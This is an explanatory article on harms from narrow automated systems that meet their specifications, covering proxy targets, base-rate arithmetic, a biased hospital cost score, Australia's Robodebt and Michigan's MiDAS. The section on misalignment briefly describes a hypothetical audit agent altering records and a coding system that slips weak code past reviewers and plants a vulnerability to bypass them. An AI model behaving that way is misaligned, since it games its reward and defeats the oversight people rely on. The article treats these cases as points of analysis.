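# Harms from narrow AI systems that do what they were specified to do

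## How a system can meet its specification and still cause harm

A narrow AI system is software built for one task, such as scoring patients, matching faces or classifying objects on a radar screen. It does not choose its own aims or plan its own steps. Hospitals, welfare agencies, police forces and armies use such systems to decide, or help people decide, who gets extra care, who owes the state money, whom to arrest and what to fire at. Sometimes people are harmed because the software breaks down, but they are also harmed when it does what its makers and buyers set it to do. The makers and buyers may have set it to predict the wrong thing, given it outdated records, or accepted a small error rate that affects thousands of people when the system is used on a whole population.

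The label "AI" fits some of these systems loosely. Australia's automated welfare debts came from an averaging rule that a clerk could have applied by hand, and the Maven system that the US military uses for targeting combines several kinds of program. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term covers military systems as different as maintenance schedulers, face-matching tools and missiles that pick their own targets. They argue that critics should name the particular system they mean, since an objection to one often does not apply to another. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, which covers only systems that can learn from data and improve their own behaviour, and so excludes a fixed averaging rule. That boundary matters little for the harms discussed here, because people can write the wrong quantity into a simple rule as easily as they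 can train a model on it. The main difference is that the mistake is harder to find in a trained model, since nobody wrote down the rule it applies.

### Specification, proxy and threshold

A system's specification consists of the quantity it predicts or the rule it applies, the data it uses, the threshold for acting and the error rate people accept. Suppose a tax office wants to find people who hide income. Nobody can observe hidden income directly, so the office trains a program on past audits that ended in a penalty, and the program scores every taxpayer. The penalty record is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. If auditors in earlier years looked harder at small traders than at anyone else, the scores will partly reflect where the auditors looked. The office must also choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a person. A lower threshold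 catches more tax cheats but also flags more honest people.

A tax office that uses a program to choose whom to audit can cause harm in several ways. If a bug attaches one taxpayer's score to another's name, the program has malfunctioned. If an official runs it on political opponents to find a pretext for auditing them, that is deliberate misuse. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. A scoring program has no aims, but a more capable AI agent in charge of the audits might, for instance, alter the records to improve its own results. Harm can also occur without any of these problems. The program can score the right person from the right records by the formula the office approved, and an honest plumber with irregular earnings can still land above the threshold and spend a year under audit.

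Official definitions of AI harm can include harm from systems that work as specified. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). It is hard to tell how common harm from systems that work as specified is. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, 43% of which involve malicious actors and misuse. The paper groups incidents by kind of harm, so the other 57% includes both software that malfunctioned and software that ran as intended. The databases also depend on press coverage, which seldom includes cases like the wrongful audit of a plumber.

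### Reliability and safety

Engineers met this problem long before machine learning. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, argues against the belief that accidents will not occur if the parts of a system do not fail. She distinguishes reliability from safety, and a system can have either without the other. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

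Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and making each part more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

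The lander's software met its requirements, but the lander as a whole failed, since NASA wanted it to land. Anyone who claims that something "worked as specified" therefore needs to state whether they mean a component or the whole system. But Leveson holds that a whole system can also be reliable and unsafe. A chemical plant may reliably make its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Making chemicals is the plant's mission, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may carry out that mission. The invented tax office's mission is to recover money. If nobody writes "do not ruin honest people" into the specification, the program can perform well by every measure the office keeps, even if it ruins them.

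Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system meets the need it was built for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Developers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, and verify that the finished system has them. A team can verify a system carefully but skip validation. For example, a hospital program could accurately predict the cost of care when the doctors need to know who is ill. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), who apply the study of industrial disasters to AI, add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that neither check generally captures how a complex system will behave in real use, because both depend on the conditions that designers thought to assume.

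Carmakers use a standard from ISO, the international standards body, for hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. A companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from inadequate specifications or performance, which can be present even when every component is working.

Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the older confusion persists in debates about AI. Dobbe points out that more accurate face recognition can be used to marginalise people more reliably. That example assumes malicious users, so it is a case of misuse. Dobbe's other example is more relevant to unintentional errors. Weather models in aviation are often wrong, yet flying stays safe because crews update the forecast with live measurements and train for sudden changes. The harm a wrong output causes depends heavily on how people respond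 to it.

### Counting the errors

A yes/no classifier is a program that decides whether to flag a person or object. Each decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a flagged person who belongs to the group the system is looking for, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A false negative is a member of the group whom the system misses, and a true negative is a non-member whom it does not flag. Which error does more harm depends on the use. A false positive in a search for suspects may send an innocent person to jail, while a false negative in a hospital may leave a sick patient without help.

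Two rates describe the false positives, and people often confuse them:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of all non-members whom the system wrongly flags.
- False discovery rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true positives). This is the share of all flagged people whom the system flags wrongly.

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people to find the 1,000 who belong to a certain group. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group, is then 0.1%. The system catches 90% of the members and has a false positive rate of 1%.

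| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 people flagged, 9,990 have nothing to do with the group, a false discovery rate of about 92%. Yet the system is right about 989,910 people out of a million, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate.

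The cause is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of members caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*].

When members of the target group are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. In a population where one person in ten is a member, the same system flags 90,000 members and 9,000 others, so only about 9% of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. A test on a sample with many members can therefore greatly understate the share of flags that will be wrong in a search of the general public, where members are rare.

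Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more members. If a stricter setting cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% but catches only 60% of members, the system flags 600 members and 999 others. About 62% of the flags are still wrong, and the system misses 400 members instead of 100. To get the false discovery rate down to 10% while still catching 900 members, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original rate. Because these two rates can differ so much, a bare "error rate", such as the 10% reported for Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to score people in Gaza as possible targets, means little unless one knows whether it is the share of innocent people who were flagged or the share of flagged people who were innocent.

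### Errors that someone accepted

An engineer who checked the 9,990 wrong flags for a fault would find none, because the specification allows for errors of this kind. The agency could not have known beforehand who would be wrongly flagged, but it could have known roughly how many people would be. When it chose a system with a 1% false positive rate and ran it on a million people, it accepted about ten thousand wrong flags.

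But if the error rate in the field is well above the one the agency accepted, the system has fallen short of its specification, and the extra errors are an ordinary performance failure. An agency that never measured the rate can hardly claim to have weighed it, but it still allowed the errors by switching the system on.

No formula gives the right rate. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for the choice of how much risk to accept. Engineers can inform this choice, but it rests on moral and political judgement. In practice, the people who decide are rarely among those the system may flag.

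The harm a false flag causes depends on how people act on it. Many narrow systems are decision-support systems, in which software recommends and a person formally decides. If each of the 10,890 flags leads to a careful second look, the 92% that are false may take up little more than staff time. If each leads to an arrest or a missile strike, the same error rate is a disaster. The person reviewing the flags is supposed to catch the false ones, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, weakens that protection.

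People also dispute who should answer for the errors that get through. Some philosophers hold that no person can fairly be blamed for certain harms done through machines, a claim known as the responsibility gap. An accountability gap exists when, in practice, no person or body has to explain the harm, pay for it or face punishment, whether or not someone is to blame.

### Is a wrong specification a kind of misalignment?

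Many AI safety researchers would object to separating misalignment from these harms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the alignment problem into inner and outer alignment. Inner alignment concerns a trained system that searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted. A tax score trained on past penalties has such a gap, so on this usage it is outer misaligned. Researchers also apply the distinction to systems that are not futuristic, such as machine-learning classifiers in *Misaligned by Design* (2025).

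A widely used industry definition of misalignment can also cover systems that meet their specifications. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent. Although "knowingly" seems to exclude a scoring program, the paper applies the word to any harmful output whose cause lies in the system or its training. Its first example is loan software that turns down minority applicants at a higher rate, and it lists flawed specifications among the sources of misalignment.

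Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system's purpose, which is what its makers optimised it for, and a goal that the system itself pursues. Every AI system has a purpose, but only some pursue a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap is not trying to do anything. The researchers write that image classifiers are generally like the cap, because training shapes them to make few errors but they do no optimising of their own. If such a system serves a bad purpose, the fault lies in people's choice of that purpose. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made a similar argument about AI in general, attributing the harm to human values that people had put into the model.

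The disagreement is partly over the word "misalignment", which can mean any gap between what people wanted and what they got. The narrower use still marks a real difference in behaviour. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that is rewarded whenever its changes to a program go live. It learns to slip weak code past its reviewers, and later plants a vulnerability so that it can release code without them. The tax score also has a bad objective, but it will never hide evidence from an auditor or resist correction. The office can fix it by changing the proxy, the data or the threshold, if someone notices the problem and wants to fix it.

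The objection also applies to only some of the harm. Outer misalignment is a fault in the objective. In the search for 1,000 people among a million, the objective may be exactly what the agency wants, and the 9,990 wrong flags come from the error rate and the base rate. A system that uses last year's records can likewise have a correct objective and still send the police to the wrong address.

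## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce, and hospitals buy software that scores patients to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the software predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were.

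The paper does not name the product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, sells through its Optum division. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the hospital used the score

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

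Ideally, the hospital would have chosen the patients the programme would help most. This benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without extra care. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developers used the patient's total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy.

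### Why an accurate forecast of cost understates some patients' needs

Suppose a health system spends $3,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $2,400 on those in group B. A patient with four conditions then costs $12,000 in group A and $9,600 in group B. If the cut-off for extra care is a predicted cost of $12,000, a patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in group B needs five. Patients in the group on which less is spent must be sicker to qualify, even if the ​forecast of cost is perfect, so a more accurate forecast would not solve the problem.

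At this hospital too, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers did not establish why, but they cite earlier work on possible causes, including difficulties with transport, jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

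At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients with the same score. Those measurements matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor.

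Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the gap, because the claims reflected how much the health system had spent on each patient, and the software used that to predict future spending.

### Passing a test on the wrong target

Checking the score against cost would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The Society of Actuaries did test the score this way when it compared ten widely used scores by how accurately they predicted cost.

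UnitedHealth applied the same standard in its response to the study. The Star Tribune quotes the company as saying that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Yet an undated product page, Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises the software for finding the people "who will benefit most" from health programmes. The company's reply amounts to verification that the model met its specification, but the advertised use called for validation against patients' needs.

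*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes this as a general weakness in how people evaluate predictive software. Developers often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they test a model against the same proxy they trained it on. One of Coston's examples is a British welfare program that was meant to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes, as its proxy.

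Coston proposes a statistical test to detect such problems. The evaluator lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one outcome that the model should not predict, such as race. The model passes only if its expected error on the forbidden outcome is larger than its expected error on every acceptable one. In a trial on university admissions, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but did not pass when it was race.

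The hospital score might well have passed this test too. If an evaluator had listed high cost as acceptable and race as forbidden, the score would probably have looked fine, since it predicted cost well. To expose the problem, the evaluator would have had to list illness as acceptable and high cost as forbidden, which would have required someone to suspect already that cost was the wrong target.

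### What happens when the target changes

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, with quite different results. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no one could have known in advance.

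They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
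| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% better indicates what a hospital could achieve by changing the target. The model trained on illness selected patients who accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions, but about a quarter less of the total spending, than those the cost model selected.

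A later analysis of data from the same study suggests that white patients as a group need not lose from the change. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict chronic conditions and compared the top 3% of patients with those selected by the hospital's score. The selected Black patients had 7.6 conditions instead of 6.5, and the selected white patients had 7.4 instead of 5.1, averaged over seven random splits of the data. The programme would have reached sicker people of both races, though some healthier white patients would have lost their places. When they judged the same models by the cost of the patients selected, they could not show an improvement over the hospital's score, though they caution that models trained on cost might have done better on that measure.

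Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected for the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in Obermeyer and colleagues' test. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted illness would have made it 29.2%.

### The case for predicting cost

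Cost has advantages as a target. Insurers record it for every claim, in the same unit, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health. It also matters to those who pay, including the many hospitals that bought such software after signing contracts that made them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable, since one aim of the programmes is to save money.

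Developers often choose what to predict partly for convenience. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). The data scientists usually built a target from whatever data they had, and weighed its validity against its simplicity, the resources it required, how easily a model could predict it and whether it would work elsewhere. If a target proved too hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another. Cost does well on most of these criteria, so developers can easily choose it despite doubts about its validity.

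Total cost was a poor choice of training target even for a payer who cared only about savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore care most about avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on illness did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable cost did better than both.

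Selecting patients by avoidable cost may still treat Black and white patients unequally. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) found that Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when researchers selected the group by either total or avoidable cost. The difference disappeared when they selected it by chronic conditions.

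*From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that insurers need forecasts of total spending to set prices and reserves, but that predicted spending alone may be the wrong way to decide who should get more care.

### Whether illness is the right target

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the sickest patients are not always the ones who benefit most from extra care. A patient in a coma on a ventilator has great needs, but a care coordinator can do little for them. A patient who has just started insulin and cannot get the pharmacy to fill the prescription may benefit a lot from a phone call.

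Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tried to predict benefit directly. They studied 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care, while others switched to ranking them by how much care management would reduce that risk. The two methods agreed on only about a fifth of the top-ranked patients. Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, against an expected 188.

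There are reasons to doubt an effect that large. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care and may profit from the software. Only 31% of the patients took part in the programme, and among them the reduction was 208 visits per 1,000 patient-months. If the new ranking helped only those who took part, the reduction across all patients should have been about 64, not 92. Some other difference between the clinics may account for the rest. The study also compared ranking patients by benefit with ranking them by risk of hospital use, so it does not show how much better a hospital would do if it stopped ranking them by cost.

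Sheth and colleagues also report that randomised trials of care management have found results ranging from large reductions in hospital use to no effect. This makes it hard to say how much harm the original score did. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the score passed over sicker Black patients, but they did not measure how many became more ill or died because they did not get a place in care management.

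### Cost as a target since 2019

Risk scores still commonly predict cost. Sheth and colleagues write that Medicaid programmes typically choose the 3% to 5% of members who get extra care by predicting either their cost or their hospital and emergency use. The two kinds of score can err in different directions. At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients but made more emergency visits, 0.35 a year against 0.19.

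Researchers are still building new cost models. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents Norwegian models that identify future high-cost patients and suggests using the models to target prevention. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to reduce disparities in care by making cost predictions more accurate for different groups of patients. Greater accuracy would not have fixed the hospital score, which already predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

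Changing the inputs does not change the target either. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026) built a score from 38 chronic conditions but judged it by how well it predicts hospital admissions and the high costs that follow.

### What the maker and the regulators did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, and hoped to include the improvement in a future version. The 84% reduction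 was measured in a test on the company's data, so it does not show what happened in hospitals afterwards.

In an undated white paper on the risk engine behind Impact Pro, Optum offers models that predict hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits. Customers can buy these as alternatives to the models that predict future cost, which Optum still offers.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The letter began an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. No public finding, fine or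 compensation appears to have followed.

The regulators addressed only the score's maker. The study did not name the hospital, which had used the score to choose patients for its programme. Few of the patients the hospital passed over would have known there was a score to challenge.

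## Australia's automated welfare debts

According to Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Australian government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used software that divided a person's income over a long period evenly into fortnights and recalculated the benefits they should have received. It used no machine learning. Like the hospital score, it relied on a quantity that was easy to obtain, average income, instead of the one that mattered, actual income in each fortnight. But here anyone who knew the rule could work out what was wrong with it, and government lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began.

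### How averaging turned correct reports into debts

The benefits depended on what a recipient earned each fortnight, but the tax office held the total that each employer had paid the person over the year. Robodebt compared that total with the earnings the recipient had reported while on benefits. If the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the software used the average fortnightly earnings calculated from the total.

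A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before the payment is reduced, and each further dollar they earn reduces it by 50 cents. A shop assistant earns A$26,000 between July and December and claims no benefit. The shop then closes, and from January to June the assistant has no earnings, correctly reports this every fortnight and receives the full benefit.

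| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| Debt according to the formula | none | A$450 |

The formula produces a debt of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights on benefits. The 10% penalty that Robodebt could add raises the total to A$6,435, almost everything the assistant received.

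A yearly total of A$26,000 would also fit someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it. That person really would owe A$5,850 for the same 13 fortnights. The formula gives both people the same debt because their yearly totals are the same. Its errors also tend to overstate what recipients owe, since people usually claim benefits when they are earning less than at other times of the year.

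The example assumes that the employer's record covered the whole year. The software often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given. If the shop had recorded the correct dates, the assistant would have had no debt. But correct dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours varied throughout the year.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, writes in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings throughout the year, particularly students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, though he found it hard to believe that the government was really using it. In an interview with ANU Reporter, he recalled thinking, "They can't possibly have done that."

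### Moving the burden of proof

Australian officials had compared welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch used to be the start of an investigation. According to a 2023 Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compliance officers previously examined the file, dealt with the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each year of records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces these passages.

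Under Robodebt, the department instead gave recipients an income figure and a period of work, and required them to explain the discrepancy online. Those who did not reply, or whose details did not explain it, could receive a debt based on the average. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although when people claimed, it had given them no reason to expect such questions.

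The predicted savings depended on removing staff from the process. The law journal LSJ reports that by late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, roughly the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year. A worker at Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

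The same worker also described malfunctions, such as counting income twice when the system misidentified an employer. These made some Robodebts wrong, but the software would still have charged the shop assistant A$5,850 if programmers had fixed every malfunction. Human reviewers might not have caught every false debt, since people often accept a computer's output, but the earlier procedure at least had them look for evidence of what the person had earned.

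### The money and the law

The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. It took money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and could stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. Officials twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led the class action, for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Holmes knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

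These totals do not show what share of the debts was wrong. Some recipients had been overpaid, and when officials later recalculated their debts by other means, some turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected from them. But the Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so an average alone could not establish a debt, even when the person did owe money.

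The tribunal that hears welfare appeals had rejected averaging in many decisions, yet the government kept using it. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It then stopped claiming debts based on averaging alone.

### Who knew, and when

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services made the payments and designed the scheme, while Social Services oversaw welfare policy. According to the Royal Commission passages that Beach quotes, Social Services' lawyers advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff also warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

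In February 2015 officials sent ministers a briefing that included this warning and the advice that Parliament would need to change the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no new law was needed. They did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the plan. Holmes found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice appeared to have reversed.

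Human Services also ran a pilot, which implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. The department went ahead anyway. Ministers expected the package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Managers measured success by how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved, so false debts could count as success. Throughout 2016 they reported good results to the minister and left out their staff's concerns.

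Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when public criticism had made its unfairness and probable illegality apparent. She found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, knew the scheme was producing inaccurate debt notices. Tudge responded to critics partly by using information about welfare recipients in the media, which Holmes called an abuse of power.

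That year the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, also examined the scheme. According to extracts published by Self Employed Australia, Holmes found that Social Services hid critical information from the Ombudsman and presented the scheme as lawful, and that some Human Services staff were also ready to mislead the investigation. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but the scheme continued for another year.

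### The defence that averaging was an old method

Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt, and officials defended it as a long-standing practice. But Holmes found that staff had used it in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real income. Robodebt did the same calculation automatically whenever the department had not received and accepted other information, using it in place of the investigation it had previously been part of.

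Officials also told the Ombudsman that an average was the best available evidence, and that they used it only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. Holmes considered it "unsound in the first place" to think that averaging alone could prove a debt. A recipient's silence does not show what they earned in a particular fortnight, because someone who fails to answer a letter may have hidden earnings but may also have lost their payslips from four years ago.

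Even a long history of use would not have made averaging lawful, because the Act determined how to calculate the benefit. Whiteford found averaging completely inconsistent with the policy approach that governments had developed since the 1980s.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that it consider setting up a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. This last measure addresses Robodebt's history more directly, because officials had advice about the rule's flaws and left it out of what they gave Cabinet.

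### Refunds, settlements and the corruption inquiry

The government agreed to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement of A$112 million to compensate people for interest and cover legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Justice Bernard Murphy said it should have been "obvious" that many welfare recipients do not have a stable income. But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

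The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the case and claim misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, they would have had to show that officials knew, or recklessly disregarded, that they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm.

The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, before any court had decided whether officials had committed misfeasance. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. He noted that misfeasance is hard to prove, but thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known.

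The second settlement provides up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million is for administering the payments and A$13.5 million is for legal costs. People who paid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof, or apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Those close to someone whose death a Robodebt helped to cause can also claim if they suffered a psychiatric illness as a result. People receive nothing for debts the department calculated from income details they supplied in reply to its letters, since those debts were not based on averaging.

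About 125,000 people will share the compensation. AAP News reported in September 2026 that they would be paid before the end of the year. The estimate given to the court had later dates, February 2027 for the last fixed payments and July 2028 for individually assessed claims.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure probably includes debts the government cancelled as well as money it paid out, because the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in debts add up to about the same amount.

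Holmes also referred six people to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head should have stayed out of that decision because of a close association with one of the six. It began investigating in April 2025 and released its results in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

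The anti-corruption investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison. They blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to the Kyabram Free Press. They were deciding only whether his conduct was corrupt, whereas Holmes had judged whether Morrison met his responsibilities as a minister.

The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. A separate public service inquiry led to fines and demotions, but no dismissals. The government has had to explain itself and pay, while individual officials have faced much lighter consequences. Many people in two departments contributed to the scheme, so it is harder to say how much of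 the harm any one of them caused.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The state acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings that no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. This false discovery rate is a share of those findings, not of everyone who claimed benefits.

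From October 2013 to August 2015 the agency issued about 50,000 fraud findings, and the state had already acknowledged that over 20,000 of them were wrong. This share is lower, but the count was incomplete because officials were still reviewing other findings from the period. MiDAS searched six years back, so some of the claims dated from 2007.

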